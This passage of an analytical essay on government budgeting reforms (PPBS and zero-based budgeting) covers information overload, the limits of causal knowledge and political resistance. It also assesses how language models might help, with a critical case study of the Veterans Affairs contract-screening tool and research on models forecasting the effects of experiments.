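Random inspection has a similar problem, because it deters misleading wording only if penalties are large or inspections are frequent. Suppose such wording saves a contract worth $200,000 in profit, and inspectors visit 5 percent of contractors and always discover the truth. A contractor who cares only about money will be deterred if the penalty exceeds $3.8 million, because a 5 percent chance of paying that much outweighs a 95 percent chance of keeping $200,000. Few governments would impose such a fine for flattering prose, most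 of which is not false. If they inspected half of the contractors, a penalty just over $200,000 would be enough, but they would need far more inspectors.

Visits also let inspectors hear from staff, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit. At the Bristol hospital where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, staff were distressed by what they saw, and a visitor might have learned of it before any statistical system detected it. Officials who use software to screen contracts from their descriptions will not hear from such people unless they also send someone to ask.

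## Information overload: more justification than anyone can read

Even if every manager reports honestly, officials may be unable to use the reports because there are too many of them. Information overload means that a procedure produces more material than the people who must decide can read and use in the time they have. If N is the number of documents, t the time each one takes and T the time available, overload occurs when

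N × t > T

The time t includes reading a document and deciding what to do about it. A government can ask for fewer documents, make each one quicker to handle, or raise T by adding readers.

Lack of knowledge is a different problem from overload, because more reading time would not fix it. A state police official told GAO that his department's measures counted traffic accidents and violations in each patrol area but did not account for population or traffic. Nobody could tell from those counts which area needed more officers, however long they studied them. Wildavsky similarly complained that under PPBS, agency heads had numbers but no analysis of causes.

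### Agriculture's review of 1962

In April 1962, three years before Johnson's order on PPBS, the Department of Agriculture told its agencies to justify their whole fiscal 1964 budgets from zero. Neither a program's age nor a law requiring it was a sufficient reason to continue it. Agencies had six weeks to write the justifications, each of which had to contain all the information needed for a decision.

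For *Comprehensive versus incremental budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (1965), Wildavsky and Hammond interviewed 57 managers who had worked closely with the new method, according to Kleiner. The department spent an estimated 180,000 hours on the reports, equivalent to 750 people working full time for six weeks. One budget officer said that a real examination of his programs would take at least a year. Most managers, short of time and with little training in the method, gathered data to support their existing programs. Many cited the laws that the instructions had told them to look beyond.

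The department's leaders largely ignored the finished reports. The review was credited with finding that one agency spent too much on files, and with a $100,000 cut in an obsolete research program, or about 56 cents for each hour spent on the review. The department dropped the method after a year. Even those who praised it did not suggest repeating it every year, though many thought it might be useful every five years.

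The department could not repeal the laws behind its programs, so even a reader with unlimited time might have found little to cut. The deadline had also made the evidence unreliable before anyone read it, because a manager who needs a year to examine his programs but has only six weeks will probably defend them instead.

### Georgia's 10,000 decision packages

Carter (1974), in *Remarks at the National Governors' Conference in Seattle, Washington*, said that zero-based budgeting had "peeled the veil of secrecy from around bureaucracy" and that a governor, a legislator or anyone else could now study state activity in detail, down to the lowest level. Georgia's managers had produced 10,000 decision packages.

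Even Pyhrr admitted that there were too many packages for Governor Carter to read. Kleiner cites a calculation by Robert Anthony, a critic of ZBB, that reading for four hours a day for two months would have allowed about one minute per package. At a more realistic ten minutes each, 10,000 packages would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 forty-hour weeks.

Ranking the packages takes even longer because they have to be compared. Sorting 10,000 packages by comparing them in pairs takes about 118,000 comparisons, even with an efficient method. At a minute each, that is nearly 2,000 hours, or a full working year. Georgia divided the work into 65 agency rankings, which averaged about 154 packages each. Pyhrr found that agencies with more than 250 to 300 packages had considerable difficulty producing a single ranking, so a typical agency could probably rank its packages, but the largest could not.

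Carter relied on summaries from his budget staff. He also met with each agency and concentrated on policy questions, new programs, capital spending, major increases and decreases, and a few packages that seemed to have problems. Kleiner remarks that this sounds much like the traditional process. The packages covered existing spending, but most of the governor's attention still went to changes.

The rankings did not last, either. When the state found extra money in 1974, Carter asked for new packages instead of moving the cut-off line down the existing lists. When the state expected less money for fiscal 1975, almost every department had to submit a new ranking. A budget analyst explained that departments had different priorities when they expected 140 percent funding than when they expected 114 percent.

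Kleiner reports that the process did give managers at every level a better understanding of what the state government did. They could learn from writing their own packages and comparing them with other managers', even if the governor never saw them. Overload was worst at the top, where someone had to choose between agencies. Later governors moved away from Carter's system, partly because of complaints that it took too much time, according to AccessWDUN, a Georgia news site.

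### The paperwork in Washington

After Carter brought zero-based budgeting (ZBB) to the federal government, GAO staff held 163 in-depth interviews in six corporations, three federal agencies, seven states, one county, OMB and Congress, and surveyed 60 more budget officers by telephone. They chose the three federal agencies partly for their reported success with ZBB, so those agencies' complaints carry extra weight. People who fill in forms may exaggerate the burden, but some of the evidence consists of page counts, which are harder to exaggerate.

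Managers at one federal agency wrote 4,478 packages for its 751 decision units. The submission filled more than 90,000 sheets, compared with about 22,500 pages before ZBB. That is about 20 sheets per package despite the two-page limit, though some were probably supporting papers or copies. OMB's own staff said that submissions had grown to two to four times their former size.

In one agency, all the regional offices and headquarters divisions spent several months on material that officials often discarded because they had no time to review it. Another agency lost almost all its budget staff after the first year. Budget officers, the people best able to use what the reform produced, told GAO that they no longer had time to analyze the budget because they were tracking forms and numbers full-time.

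Much of the paperwork repeated the same facts in different arrangements. The Environmental Protection Agency's work on air pollution appeared in four mismatched lists of activities, one each for the authorizing law, the president's budget, ZBB and the appropriations committees. Before ZBB, agencies could reuse much of what they wrote for the president's budget to make their case to Congress. Under ZBB, they had to prepare separate submissions.

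The computers of the time did not remove the burden. One agency that had previously prepared its budget by hand reserved its computer for the zero-based budget for a whole week, while all other computing waited. Rolandi suggested in 2020 that ZBB had seemed cumbersome because it came before spreadsheets and cloud software, which is partly right. Officials in one state complained that whenever a budget assumption changed, they had to recalculate all the earlier estimates in the package. A spreadsheet does that at once, but someone would still have had to read the written justification beside the numbers.

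A few organizations did use ZBB successfully, and all of them had simplified it to suit their needs. In 1978 San Mateo County, California, used it to prepare for Proposition 13, a ballot measure that limited property taxes. Officials drew up one budget in case the measure passed and another in case it failed. After it passed and state aid arrived, they used ZBB to decide what to restore. The final budget was 83 percent of the previous year's. The tax limit forced the cut, but officials in a small government with a simplified procedure could use the packages to decide what to cut.

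### Reviewing fewer programs

GAO proposed that OMB and the agencies agree each spring on which programs would receive a full review. The others would supply only the minimum needed to rank them. If the agency with 90,000 sheets had fully reviewed a fifth of its units each year, at the same 120 sheets per unit, those reviews would have needed about 18,000 sheets. Four sheets from each of the other 600 units would have brought the total to 20,400, slightly less than before ZBB.

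OMB rejected the idea, saying that its spring review already identified programs for special attention but that it would still require decision packages for every program. GAO answered that this requirement was incompatible with the flexibility OMB said it wanted agencies to have.

OMB's position had some merit, because a program that supplies only four sheets can avoid serious questions for years, which leaves its base as safe as it was under incremental budgeting. But officials did not have time to read everything OMB required, so some programs avoided serious questions anyway, whereas GAO's plan would at least have let officials choose which ones.

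Georgia eventually adopted a version of that plan. The Georgia Code (2018) requires each agency to use zero-based budgeting at least once every ten years, and bars the state's budget offices from requiring it more than once every eight. The offices must also balance the number of submissions against the staff available to prepare and review them. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Procedures for Zero Based Budget Analysis* accordingly limits detailed evaluations to selected programs. If Georgia spread 10,000 packages evenly over eight to ten years, one person would need about four to five weeks a year to read the 1,000 to 1,250 due annually, at ten minutes each.

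### What a language model could read

Overload is the failure of the old reforms that AI seems best placed to relieve. A current language model can read a two-page package in seconds, and many copies can work at once. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. Suppose each package has 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading all 10,000 packages would cost about $65, and the 118,000 comparisons needed to rank them would cost about $1,500. The model's written answers would cost extra, but even ten times these amounts would be less than the cost of one analyst for a year.

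A model could also do work that no reader in the 1970s had time for. It could match the Environmental Protection Agency's four lists, so that staff wrote each fact only once. It could find two offices in different departments that serve the same people, or flag a workload figure that contradicts last year's. When the total funding available changed, officials could get a new draft ranking the same afternoon, without asking every department to start again.

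The largest gain would be in reviewing the base, meaning existing spending. Incremental budgeting saves effort by ignoring most of it, but that saving matters much less once reading takes little effort. The dispute between GAO and OMB also becomes easier to settle, because officials could have a model screen every program and then choose a few for full review. This argument is better than Rolandi's about spreadsheets, since language models can work directly on written justifications like those that piled up in 1977.

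### When justifications are cheap to write

Managers can use the same models to write their submissions. The 180,000 hours that Agriculture spent were a burden, but the work of writing also limited how much anyone could submit. If models reduce that work, N may rise as the reading time falls.

Suppose a funder awards 1,000 research grants, each worth $50,000 to the winner, and an application costs $10,000 in time. If people apply as long as the expected winnings cover the cost, the funder will receive 5,000 applications, each with a 20 percent chance. If AI cuts the cost to $2,500, applications will rise to 20,000 and the chance will fall to 5 percent. Applicants will still spend $50 million worth of time in total, and reviewers will have four times as much to read.

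The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, provides some evidence of this. In July 2025 it announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, reported that some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and that AI might have generated some of the applications. NIH said that relatively few investigators submitted more than six a year, so the notice is evidence of a problem with a small group and does not show that AI had greatly increased applications in general. NIH had also barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI on applications, to protect confidentiality, so AI could speed up the writing of applications but not their review.

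A budget office is less likely than a research funder to receive a surge of new submissions, because an agency cannot create 40 programs as easily as a scientist can draft 40 proposals. The submissions are more likely to get longer or include more funding levels. Officials can limit both, but the agency with 90,000 sheets already had a two-page limit on each package. If one bureau attaches a long technical annex that took an hour to generate, its rivals have reason to attach one too.

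Automatic drafting could also remove one of ZBB's few benefits. Georgia's managers learned about their programs partly by describing what they would do with less money. A manager who approves a generated package may never work through those choices, so the office above may receive a better-written document from someone who knows less about the program.

### Whoever writes the summary

If the volume stays at 10,000 packages and a model reduces each to a 20-word sentence, the sentences will total 200,000 words and take more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A summary short enough for a governor to read must therefore leave out most packages, and the model's instructions largely determine which ones.

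Georgia's experience supports this concern, though people did the summarizing there. Carter's staff helped him get through the paperwork, and he spent most of his time on changes, problems and new programs. An official who asks a model for "significant changes" will get much the same list, which again leaves out the base. A model that reads everything could also help review the base, but an official would have to ask for that, for example by requesting a list of programs whose original purpose has ended.

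Summaries can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If a model misstates the decisive point in 2 percent of the packages, 200 of the 10,000 summaries will be misleading. An official who checks 100 at random will find two on average, which gives a rough estimate of the error rate but doesn't identify the other 198.

Software has an advantage over a staff memorandum. Carter could not easily have sent his analysts back through 10,000 packages with a new question. An official can have a model reread that many for about another $65, and can open the original package behind any sentence that looks odd. How much protection this gives depends on whether officials ask the second question.

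### The time it takes to judge

AI can almost eliminate the reading time in t, but not the time officials need to reach a decision. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 packages should be cut, and a model flags 90 percent of them, along with 10 percent of the rest. Officials must then separate 450 correct flags from 950 mistaken ones.

If each check takes half an hour, the 1,400 flags require 700 hours. Checking every package would take 5,000 hours, so the model cuts the work by 86 percent. An OMB examiner has about 340 working hours in October and November, when the office reviews agencies' requests, so two examiners could just about finish in time.

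A proper check may take much longer, however, because an examiner might have to telephone the program's staff, find out who depends on the program and ask whether another office could take it over. At two days per flag, the same list would take 22,400 hours, or about 66 examiners for the two months. The budget officer at Agriculture had this kind of work in mind when he said he needed a year, and reading was probably a small part of the work.

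So the evidence that judgment remains a bottleneck is fairly strong, though it comes mainly from before AI. Officials with too many flags to check may accept them unchecked, which would make the overload harder to see without reducing it. Georgia's rule of matching submissions to available staff would also work for flags. If each check takes two days, an examiner with 340 hours can handle about 21. The office could set the model to flag that many packages per examiner and leave the rest for a later year.

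## Not knowing what a cut would do

An examiner who spends two days on one program can learn what it costs and who depends on it, and still not know what would happen without it. Missing causal knowledge means not knowing what a change in funding would do, however much data is at hand. In the notation used earlier, a program with budget x achieves f(x), so cutting an amount c loses

f(x) − f(x − c)

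In any one year, officials see the program at only one level of funding. If the clinic in the earlier example receives its full $40 million, its records will show how many of its patients went to hospital, but not how many would have gone if it had received $32 million. Officials can only estimate that second number, so they can only estimate the difference between the two, which is 400 hospital stays in that example.

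More records of the same kind don't solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose an extra $8 million for a clinic prevents 400 hospital stays a year, but governments tend to give the money to towns with sicker residents, who would otherwise have 600 more stays than residents elsewhere. An analyst who compares towns will find 200 more stays where clinics have more money, as if the money did harm. With 20 clinics, the margin of error might be 300 stays, and the analyst would rightly be unsure. With 2,000 clinics, it would shrink to about 30, and the analyst would be almost certain, wrongly, that the money increased hospital stays. A different kind of evidence would help. For example, if a lottery decided which towns got the money first, sicker towns would be no more likely to get it than others.

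### Wildavsky's argument from calculation

Wildavsky had long predicted that PPBS would run into political trouble. In his 1969 article *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, he wrote that he could have predicted its failure without mentioning politics, because the difficulties of calculation were enough to cause it. He summed them up by saying that "no one knows how to do program budgeting". People knew in general what it should look like, but not what it should be in any particular case. An order to adopt PPBS was in effect an order to find better policies, and there is no formula for finding them.

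This argument is separate from the problem of value weights. Even if every official in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had agreed on what a year of schooling was worth, they would still have needed to know how much schooling another million dollars would produce.

Wildavsky thought the Defense Department was a misleading model for other departments. It had analysts who had worked on military problems for years, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the Air Force. They had a body of theory, and their goals were fairly clear. The department also tolerated error, and its budget was rising, which made mistaken studies easier to absorb. Most civilian agencies had few of these advantages when Johnson's order reached them. They had to recruit analysts, invent theories and produce results at the same time.

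Alain Enthoven, who had run the Pentagon's systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith gave a more hopeful account in the same congressional volume. They presented analysis as an aid to judgment. One of its main rules was that it should be open and explicit, so that opponents could see and challenge its data and assumptions. On this view, an agency can start before it has a good theory, because criticism of the early studies will improve the later ones.

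Some of the department's best-known calculations support both sides. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) estimates what a nuclear attack would do to the Soviet Union. Delivering 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 percent of its industry, and 800 would destroy about 77 percent. Nobody had data from such a war, but analysts knew what a blast does to buildings and where the factories were. They could therefore estimate the damage at several levels of spending and show that the second 400 warheads added very little to industrial losses. The calculation could not show how much destruction was needed to deter an attack, which was the purpose of the weapons.

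Analysts of schools and hospitals had nothing comparable to the physics of blast. Alice Rivlin, who had led planning and evaluation at Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote the volume's chapter on that department. She defended PPBS as a common-sense approach to decisions but acknowledged how little the department knew about how well its programs worked. In *Systematic Thinking for Social Action* (1971), she proposed that the government systematically try different methods in different places to learn which worked. She and Wildavsky largely agreed about what officials didn't know in the 1960s, but she was more confident that they could find out.

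Wildavsky's claim is too strong if it means analysis was impossible outside Defense, since Marvin and Rouse found some civilian agencies making real use of it. A study can also improve a decision without explaining a whole program. But his argument accounts well for a weakness both reforms shared. Each relied on guesses about what a program would achieve with different funding, though different people made them. Under ZBB, the manager who wrote a decision package had to state what an activity would achieve at each level of funding, but had usually seen only one of those levels.

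### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

Using a screening tool to label a contract unnecessary involves the same guess. The best-documented example comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics and depends on contractors for much of their support work.

The department had begun canceling contracts before it had the tool. In February 2025 its secretary, Doug Collins, celebrated an estimated $2 billion in savings from canceling contracts for things like "PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes". A day later the department began reversing some of the cancellations because they might have affected medical care, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. In early March, after reviewing nearly 2,000 contracts, it settled on canceling 585, worth about $1.8 billion, as Edwards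 reported in *VA to Phase Out $1.8B in Non-Mission-Critical, Duplicative Contracts* (2025).

Sahil Lavingia arrived at the department on March 17 to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk. He was a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, and he had no experience in health care or government. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time, though the department he was assigned to put the number at 76,000. He used AI to help write the code for his tool and finished the first version on his second day.

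The tool sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model that the department already had a contract to use. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text. The model extracted details such as the contract number and total value on a first pass, then decided on a second whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.

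ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of the prompt, the written instructions to the model. The main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. Other instructions were to look for diversity programs, "soft services" and work that the department's own staff could easily do, and to consider whether prices were reasonable. The prompt included no explanation of which contracts the law required, what a reasonable price would be or how the department worked. Lavingia thought one part of it had come from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, and none dealt with contracts it had flagged by mistake.

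The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would total about $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. More than 500 contracts were on the list because the model classed the work as easy to bring in-house. Others paid for internet service, which the model classed as several layers removed from patient care.

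One contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model recorded every detail of the contract as "not found", then marked it munchable for lack of evidence that it was essential. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients".

ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list. They included contracts to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments, to analyze blood samples for a research project, and to provide tools to measure and improve nursing care. The total could be higher, because the department would not release a full list. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, since officials were also looking for contracts to cut in other ways.

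Lavingia admitted the tool made mistakes and blamed them partly on the deadline and the old models. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said department staff had corrected the wrong values and nobody had ended a contract without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said employees and senior officials checked each decision several times, and the department would not cancel services for veterans or work it couldn't do itself unless it had a contingency plan.

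In a letter of June 13, 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025). The committee's minority staff had examined more than 650 contracts canceled since January 20. They judged that most had served veterans directly or supported critical operations, and said the department had shown no evidence of contingency planning. The staff worked for the department's political opponents, but their list of what the contracts paid for is specific, including more than 15 contracts for nursing-home care and others for cancer registries and boiler maintenance.

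The inspector general reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contract actions under review, the department had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). These figures don't match the senators' count because an action can be part of a contract, such as a single order. The department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, though the department generally followed the rules for ending contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*).

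Officials told the inspector general that the terminations had no negative impact. The senators had asked about every cancellation since January 20, two months before the tool existed, so the totals do not measure the tool's effect.

### Errors a better model would fix

Models have improved greatly since the spring of 2025, and some of the tool's mistakes would now be easy to avoid. Others would remain, because avoiding them required facts that the contract didn't contain.

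| Error | Where the missing fact was | Would a current model with the whole contract avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small contracts valued at $34 million | Public spending databases | Mostly, though looking up the figure is safer |
| Ceiling lifts treated as inessential | The contract | Yes |
| Internet service treated as remote from care | General knowledge of hospitals | Probably |
| Work treated as easy to bring in-house | Staffing records and managers' knowledge | No |
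| Prices judged without a standard | Other contracts | No |
| Harm from ending a service unknown | Often no record at all | No |

In-house work is the clearest case where reading the whole contract is not enough. Even a contract that describes a task in full may not show whether anyone on the department's staff has the skill and time to take it over. In 2025 the department had frozen hiring and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia said he didn't want to cut contracts if the department would then have to hire people, which the freeze prevented. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that taking such work in-house could also draw staff away from patients.

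An agency could probably avoid many of these errors by giving a newer tool its staffing records, vacancy lists and the prices of similar contracts. But some of the information that matters is known only to the people doing the work. At a forum in Washington covered by ProPublica, Benjamin Ambrose said his job under a canceled contract had been to fix errors between the department's computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody was left to do it. A staffing database might list many computer specialists without showing that only one small team knew how to repair those errors.

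Managers can know exactly who does what and still not know what would happen if the work stopped. They may know, for example, that a hospital's own technicians have no time to service the ceiling lifts. Before cutting the contractor who does it, they would still have to estimate how many lifts would fail, how often someone would get hurt, and how soon the hospital would find another contractor.

A tool without this information could at least mark the effect of a cut as unknown. Lavingia's tool treated missing evidence as a reason to cancel, which is a poor rule when a mistaken cancellation can do far more damage than the contract costs. Suppose a maintenance contract costs $35,000 a year, and ending it would do $350,000 worth of harm if the work is necessary. Canceling makes sense only if the chance that the work is necessary is below 10 percent. A model with no information about the contract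 has no basis for an estimate that low.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

An agency could also use a language model to forecast what a cut would do. Rivlin's experiments take years and cost millions of dollars, while a forecast takes minutes. If the forecasts are accurate, AI would weaken a cause of failure that PPBS could do little about.

Realistic answers alone are poor evidence that a model can predict what a cut would do. A model might correctly state that 60 percent of people who complete a training course find work, but be unable to estimate how many would have found work without it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection. A fair test has to compare predicted effects with measured ones.

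Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tried this on 276 experiments from the economics literature and reported that their system predicted the outcomes with 78 percent accuracy. It did worse on experiments involving complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which also arise in many government programs. Because the experiments came from well-known published work, some of the results might also have been in the model's training data.

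A newer paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026), largely avoids that problem by using results that first became public after the models' training data ended. Economists often register a plan before they run a study, describing what they will do and measure. Vivalt gave these plans to models without internet access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and nearly all the studies assigned people or places to the program at random.

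Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much the outcome normally varies. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, and the average error was 0.098. Its mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

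Some results may still have leaked into the training data, for instance through a conference talk. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded the affected papers. When she also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

These forecasts are impressive, but a close budget decision may need more accurate ones. In the job-training example, restoring the funding would put 300 more people in work. If the program trains 6,000 people and about half would find jobs anyway, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The median error of 0.053 standard deviations is then about 2.7 points, or 160 people.

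Part of the measured error comes from chance variation in the experiments. After Vivalt subtracted it, where the papers gave enough information, the mean squared error fell to 0.0145. Its square root is 0.12 standard deviations, or about 360 people. With the first set of weights from the earlier table, job training scores 300 points and road repair scores 240. If the forecast errors follow a normal curve of that width and the road figure is exact, the chance that job training's true score is higher is only about 57 percent. If the model had forecast 700 jobs instead of 300, the chance would be about 90 percent.

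So the forecasts can help officials separate large effects from small ones, but often can't show which of two similar effects is larger. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A budget office could use the width of the range to decide which programs need a proper trial before anyone cuts them. PPBS had asked agencies to state their main uncertainties, but analysts had no comparable record for checking whether they overstated or understated them.

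Most budget items are specified less precisely than the studies in this sample. A registered plan names a treatment, a group of people, an outcome and a date, but a contract for boiler maintenance seldom states what would count as success, let alone how to measure it. Even with registered plans, Vivalt's procedure couldn't match most of the 14,103 possible questions it drew from them to a single number in the finished papers. Forecasts also tended to be better when the plans were longer.

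Stopping a program may also have a different effect from starting one. An experiment might show that a new counseling service keeps 50 people in work, but not what happens when a government closes an old one. The counselors find other jobs, and their clients may miss payments before they learn where else to go. Restoring the money a year later does not bring the counselors back. A cut across all 170 veterans' hospitals could also have effects that a trial in a few hospitals would not reveal, such as putting the only supplier of a service out of business.

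By the carry-over test, AI weakens this cause of failure most for programs that resemble those in published experiments, such as job training or cash payments. An allocation tool could use forecasts of their effects as the estimates of f(x) that PPBS staffs mostly lacked. Vivalt's results give much less reason to trust a screening tool's assessments of thousands of support contracts, because economists rarely run experiments on services such as ceiling-lift maintenance.

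### Judging proposals that have no results yet

The problem is harder for research grants, because a funder must choose between projects before anyone has carried them out, and the best may be those least like earlier work. *TASTE* (August 2026), a post by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton on Anthropic's alignment science blog, examines whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. *TasteVal* (2026) measures the research taste of AI systems against that of human experts.

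Experts can be wrong about which proposal would produce the better research, so a model's agreement or disagreement with them would not prove whether it had chosen well. Vivalt's study is stronger in this respect because it compared forecasts with results.

A research funder could try something similar with its old applications: have a model rank them and check the ranking against what the projects produced. But the funder has results only for the projects it funded, so it could not learn whether the model was right to rank a rejected application above a funded one. The model's training data might also include accounts of the successful projects.

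### Learning from the cuts themselves

If neither records nor forecasts can show what a cut would do, a government can make the cut in stages and observe the effects. Veterans Affairs could have chosen half of its hospitals at random, ended one type of contract there first, and compared them with the rest. This is Rivlin's proposal applied to cuts. The results could also be used to check an AI tool's forecasts.

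With 85 hospitals in each group and a single comparison at the end, such a trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more, measured across hospitals. Using each hospital's earlier records would help, but a contract that prevents two or three serious accidents a year across the whole system would probably still look useless. For such contracts, the technician who services the lifts may be a better source than either the trial or the model. Some harms are also too serious to allow for the sake of a test.

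Staged cuts work well for services whose effects are quick, numerous and reversible, such as appointment reminders or help with claims. They work poorly for research. If the department stops maintaining a gene-sequencing machine, researchers may never develop a treatment that depended on it, and hospital records won't show the loss.

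## Political resistance, and whether it is a defect or the purpose of a budget

Somebody would probably object to ending a contract even if a trial showed that it achieved nothing. Political resistance is action by legislators, agencies, beneficiaries or staff to block, delay or reverse an allocation. People resist cuts for at least four reasons, some of them good, but reformers usually treat resistance as an obstacle.

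### Four reasons to resist a cut

If the local government in the earlier example proposed closing its clinic, some of the resistance would be bureaucratic inertia. Officials would have to end leases, reassign nurses and move patient records, and they might put off that work even if they had no opinion about the clinic's value.

Patients and their council member would oppose the closure to protect a constituency's interests. Suppose the closure saves $10 million a year, or $10 for each of a million taxpayers, and costs 2,000 patients $3,000 each, or $6 million. The net gain is $4 million, but each patient has 300 times as much at stake as each taxpayer, so the patients will fill the hearing room. Such resistance can defeat a worthwhile cut. It can also reveal facts that no record contains, because the people who depend on a service often know best what it does.

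Other council members may accept every figure and still vote to keep the clinic because they value health more than roads. This is honest disagreement about goals, and better evidence may not change anyone's mind.

The last reason is the legislature's constitutional power over spending. A committee that refuses to end a program may be standing by its own earlier decision. Calling that "resistance" takes the executive's point of view, since the committee could equally say the executive is resisting the law.

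A single vote can have all four causes, so they are hard to tell apart from outside, but different things work on each. A firm deadline may overcome inertia, and compensation may satisfy a constituency. Disagreement about goals ends in a vote or a bargain, and only a new law can change an appropriation.

### Whether Congress defeated the old reforms

In its 1997 history, GAO concluded that PPBS and ZBB faltered largely because the executive branch deliberately developed its plans and measures apart from Congress. The two branches had not agreed on a program's goals, so they had no shared idea of what good performance was or how to measure it. GAO also convened panels of officials and legislative staff, and their answers suggest why agreement was difficult. The legislative staff wanted near-term results, information presented the same way each year, and someone to hold accountable, while agency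 officials wanted long-term goals and the freedom to adapt.

GAO works for Congress, so it had some reason to favor an explanation in which the executive should have consulted Congress more. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 partly tests that explanation, because it required agencies to consult Congress about their goals and to measure performance using the activities already listed in the budget. Ten years later, OMB wrote that the law was well-intentioned but had not met its objectives. OMB was promoting a replacement at the time, so it was not neutral either, but consulting Congress does not seem to have been enough.

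The timing of ZBB's disappointing results is also evidence against the simple explanation that Congress blocked the reform. Schick found that the president's fiscal 1979 budget was already close to what incremental budgeting would have produced, before Congress had voted on it. Agencies may have held back cuts they expected Congress to reject, just as they padded requests they expected it to trim. But the records don't show whether agencies left out a cut for that reason or because nobody thought it worth making.

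*Can Zero-Base Budgeting Be Successfully Applied to the Federal Budget Process?* (1979), an article by GAO's controller, points out that ZBB helps top managers rank programs that compete for money, but nobody in the federal government ranks them all. Texas Instruments had a chief executive, and Georgia had a governor with strong influence over the budget. Congress divides the work among many committees, which often represent contrasting political interests.

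### When a majority has no ranking

A legislature may not even have a ranking for an analyst to discover. In the clinic example, the local government can afford to restore any two of its three programs to their current level. Suppose three council members agree about what each restoration would achieve but value the results differently. The table shows the points each member gives each restoration, using weights like those in the earlier table.

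| Council member | Clinic | Job training | Road repair | Restoration the member would drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 240 | Road repair |
| B | 400 | 600 | 420 | Clinic |
| C | 400 | 300 | 420 | Job training |

Members B and C would rather drop the clinic than road repair. A and C would rather drop job training than the clinic, and A and B would rather drop road repair than job training. Whichever cut is proposed, a majority prefers a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in which a majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent.

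In practice, the order of the votes or a trade over another bill would decide the outcome. An allocation tool could instead add up the members' points, and road repair would lose with 1,080 points against 1,200 for each of the others. But that rule rewards any member who exaggerates, and somebody has to choose the rule. Taking the weights from elected officials therefore still leaves a political decision to make, even when they all state their values openly.

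### Two readings of the same history

People have drawn opposite lessons from the conflict between analysis and politics. Some think the analysts found better uses for public money but politicians ignored them to protect hospitals and bases, so budgeting should be insulated from political pressure. Others think the analysts misunderstood what a budget is for. In their view, it has to divide money in a way that people with different goals will accept, so bargaining is part of budgeting.

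GAO took a position close to the second. It wrote that PPBS and ZBB had assumed systematic analysis could substitute for political judgment, and that this "ultimately proved unsustainable". GAO held that performance information can change the terms of a debate without determining the decision. Some analysts had seen the difficulty early. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) thought people had wasted far too much attention on whether such analysis was desirable in the abstract, and he wanted to know how it worked in a "highly politicized environment".

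The political scientist Nelson Polsby, writing in the same 1969 congressional volume as Wildavsky, pointed out that Congress does its own policy work. Members of the House specialize for years in the subjects of their committees, while senators use hearings and speeches to develop new proposals and build support for them. When an executive study reaches Congress, members have therefore already been debating its subject for some time.

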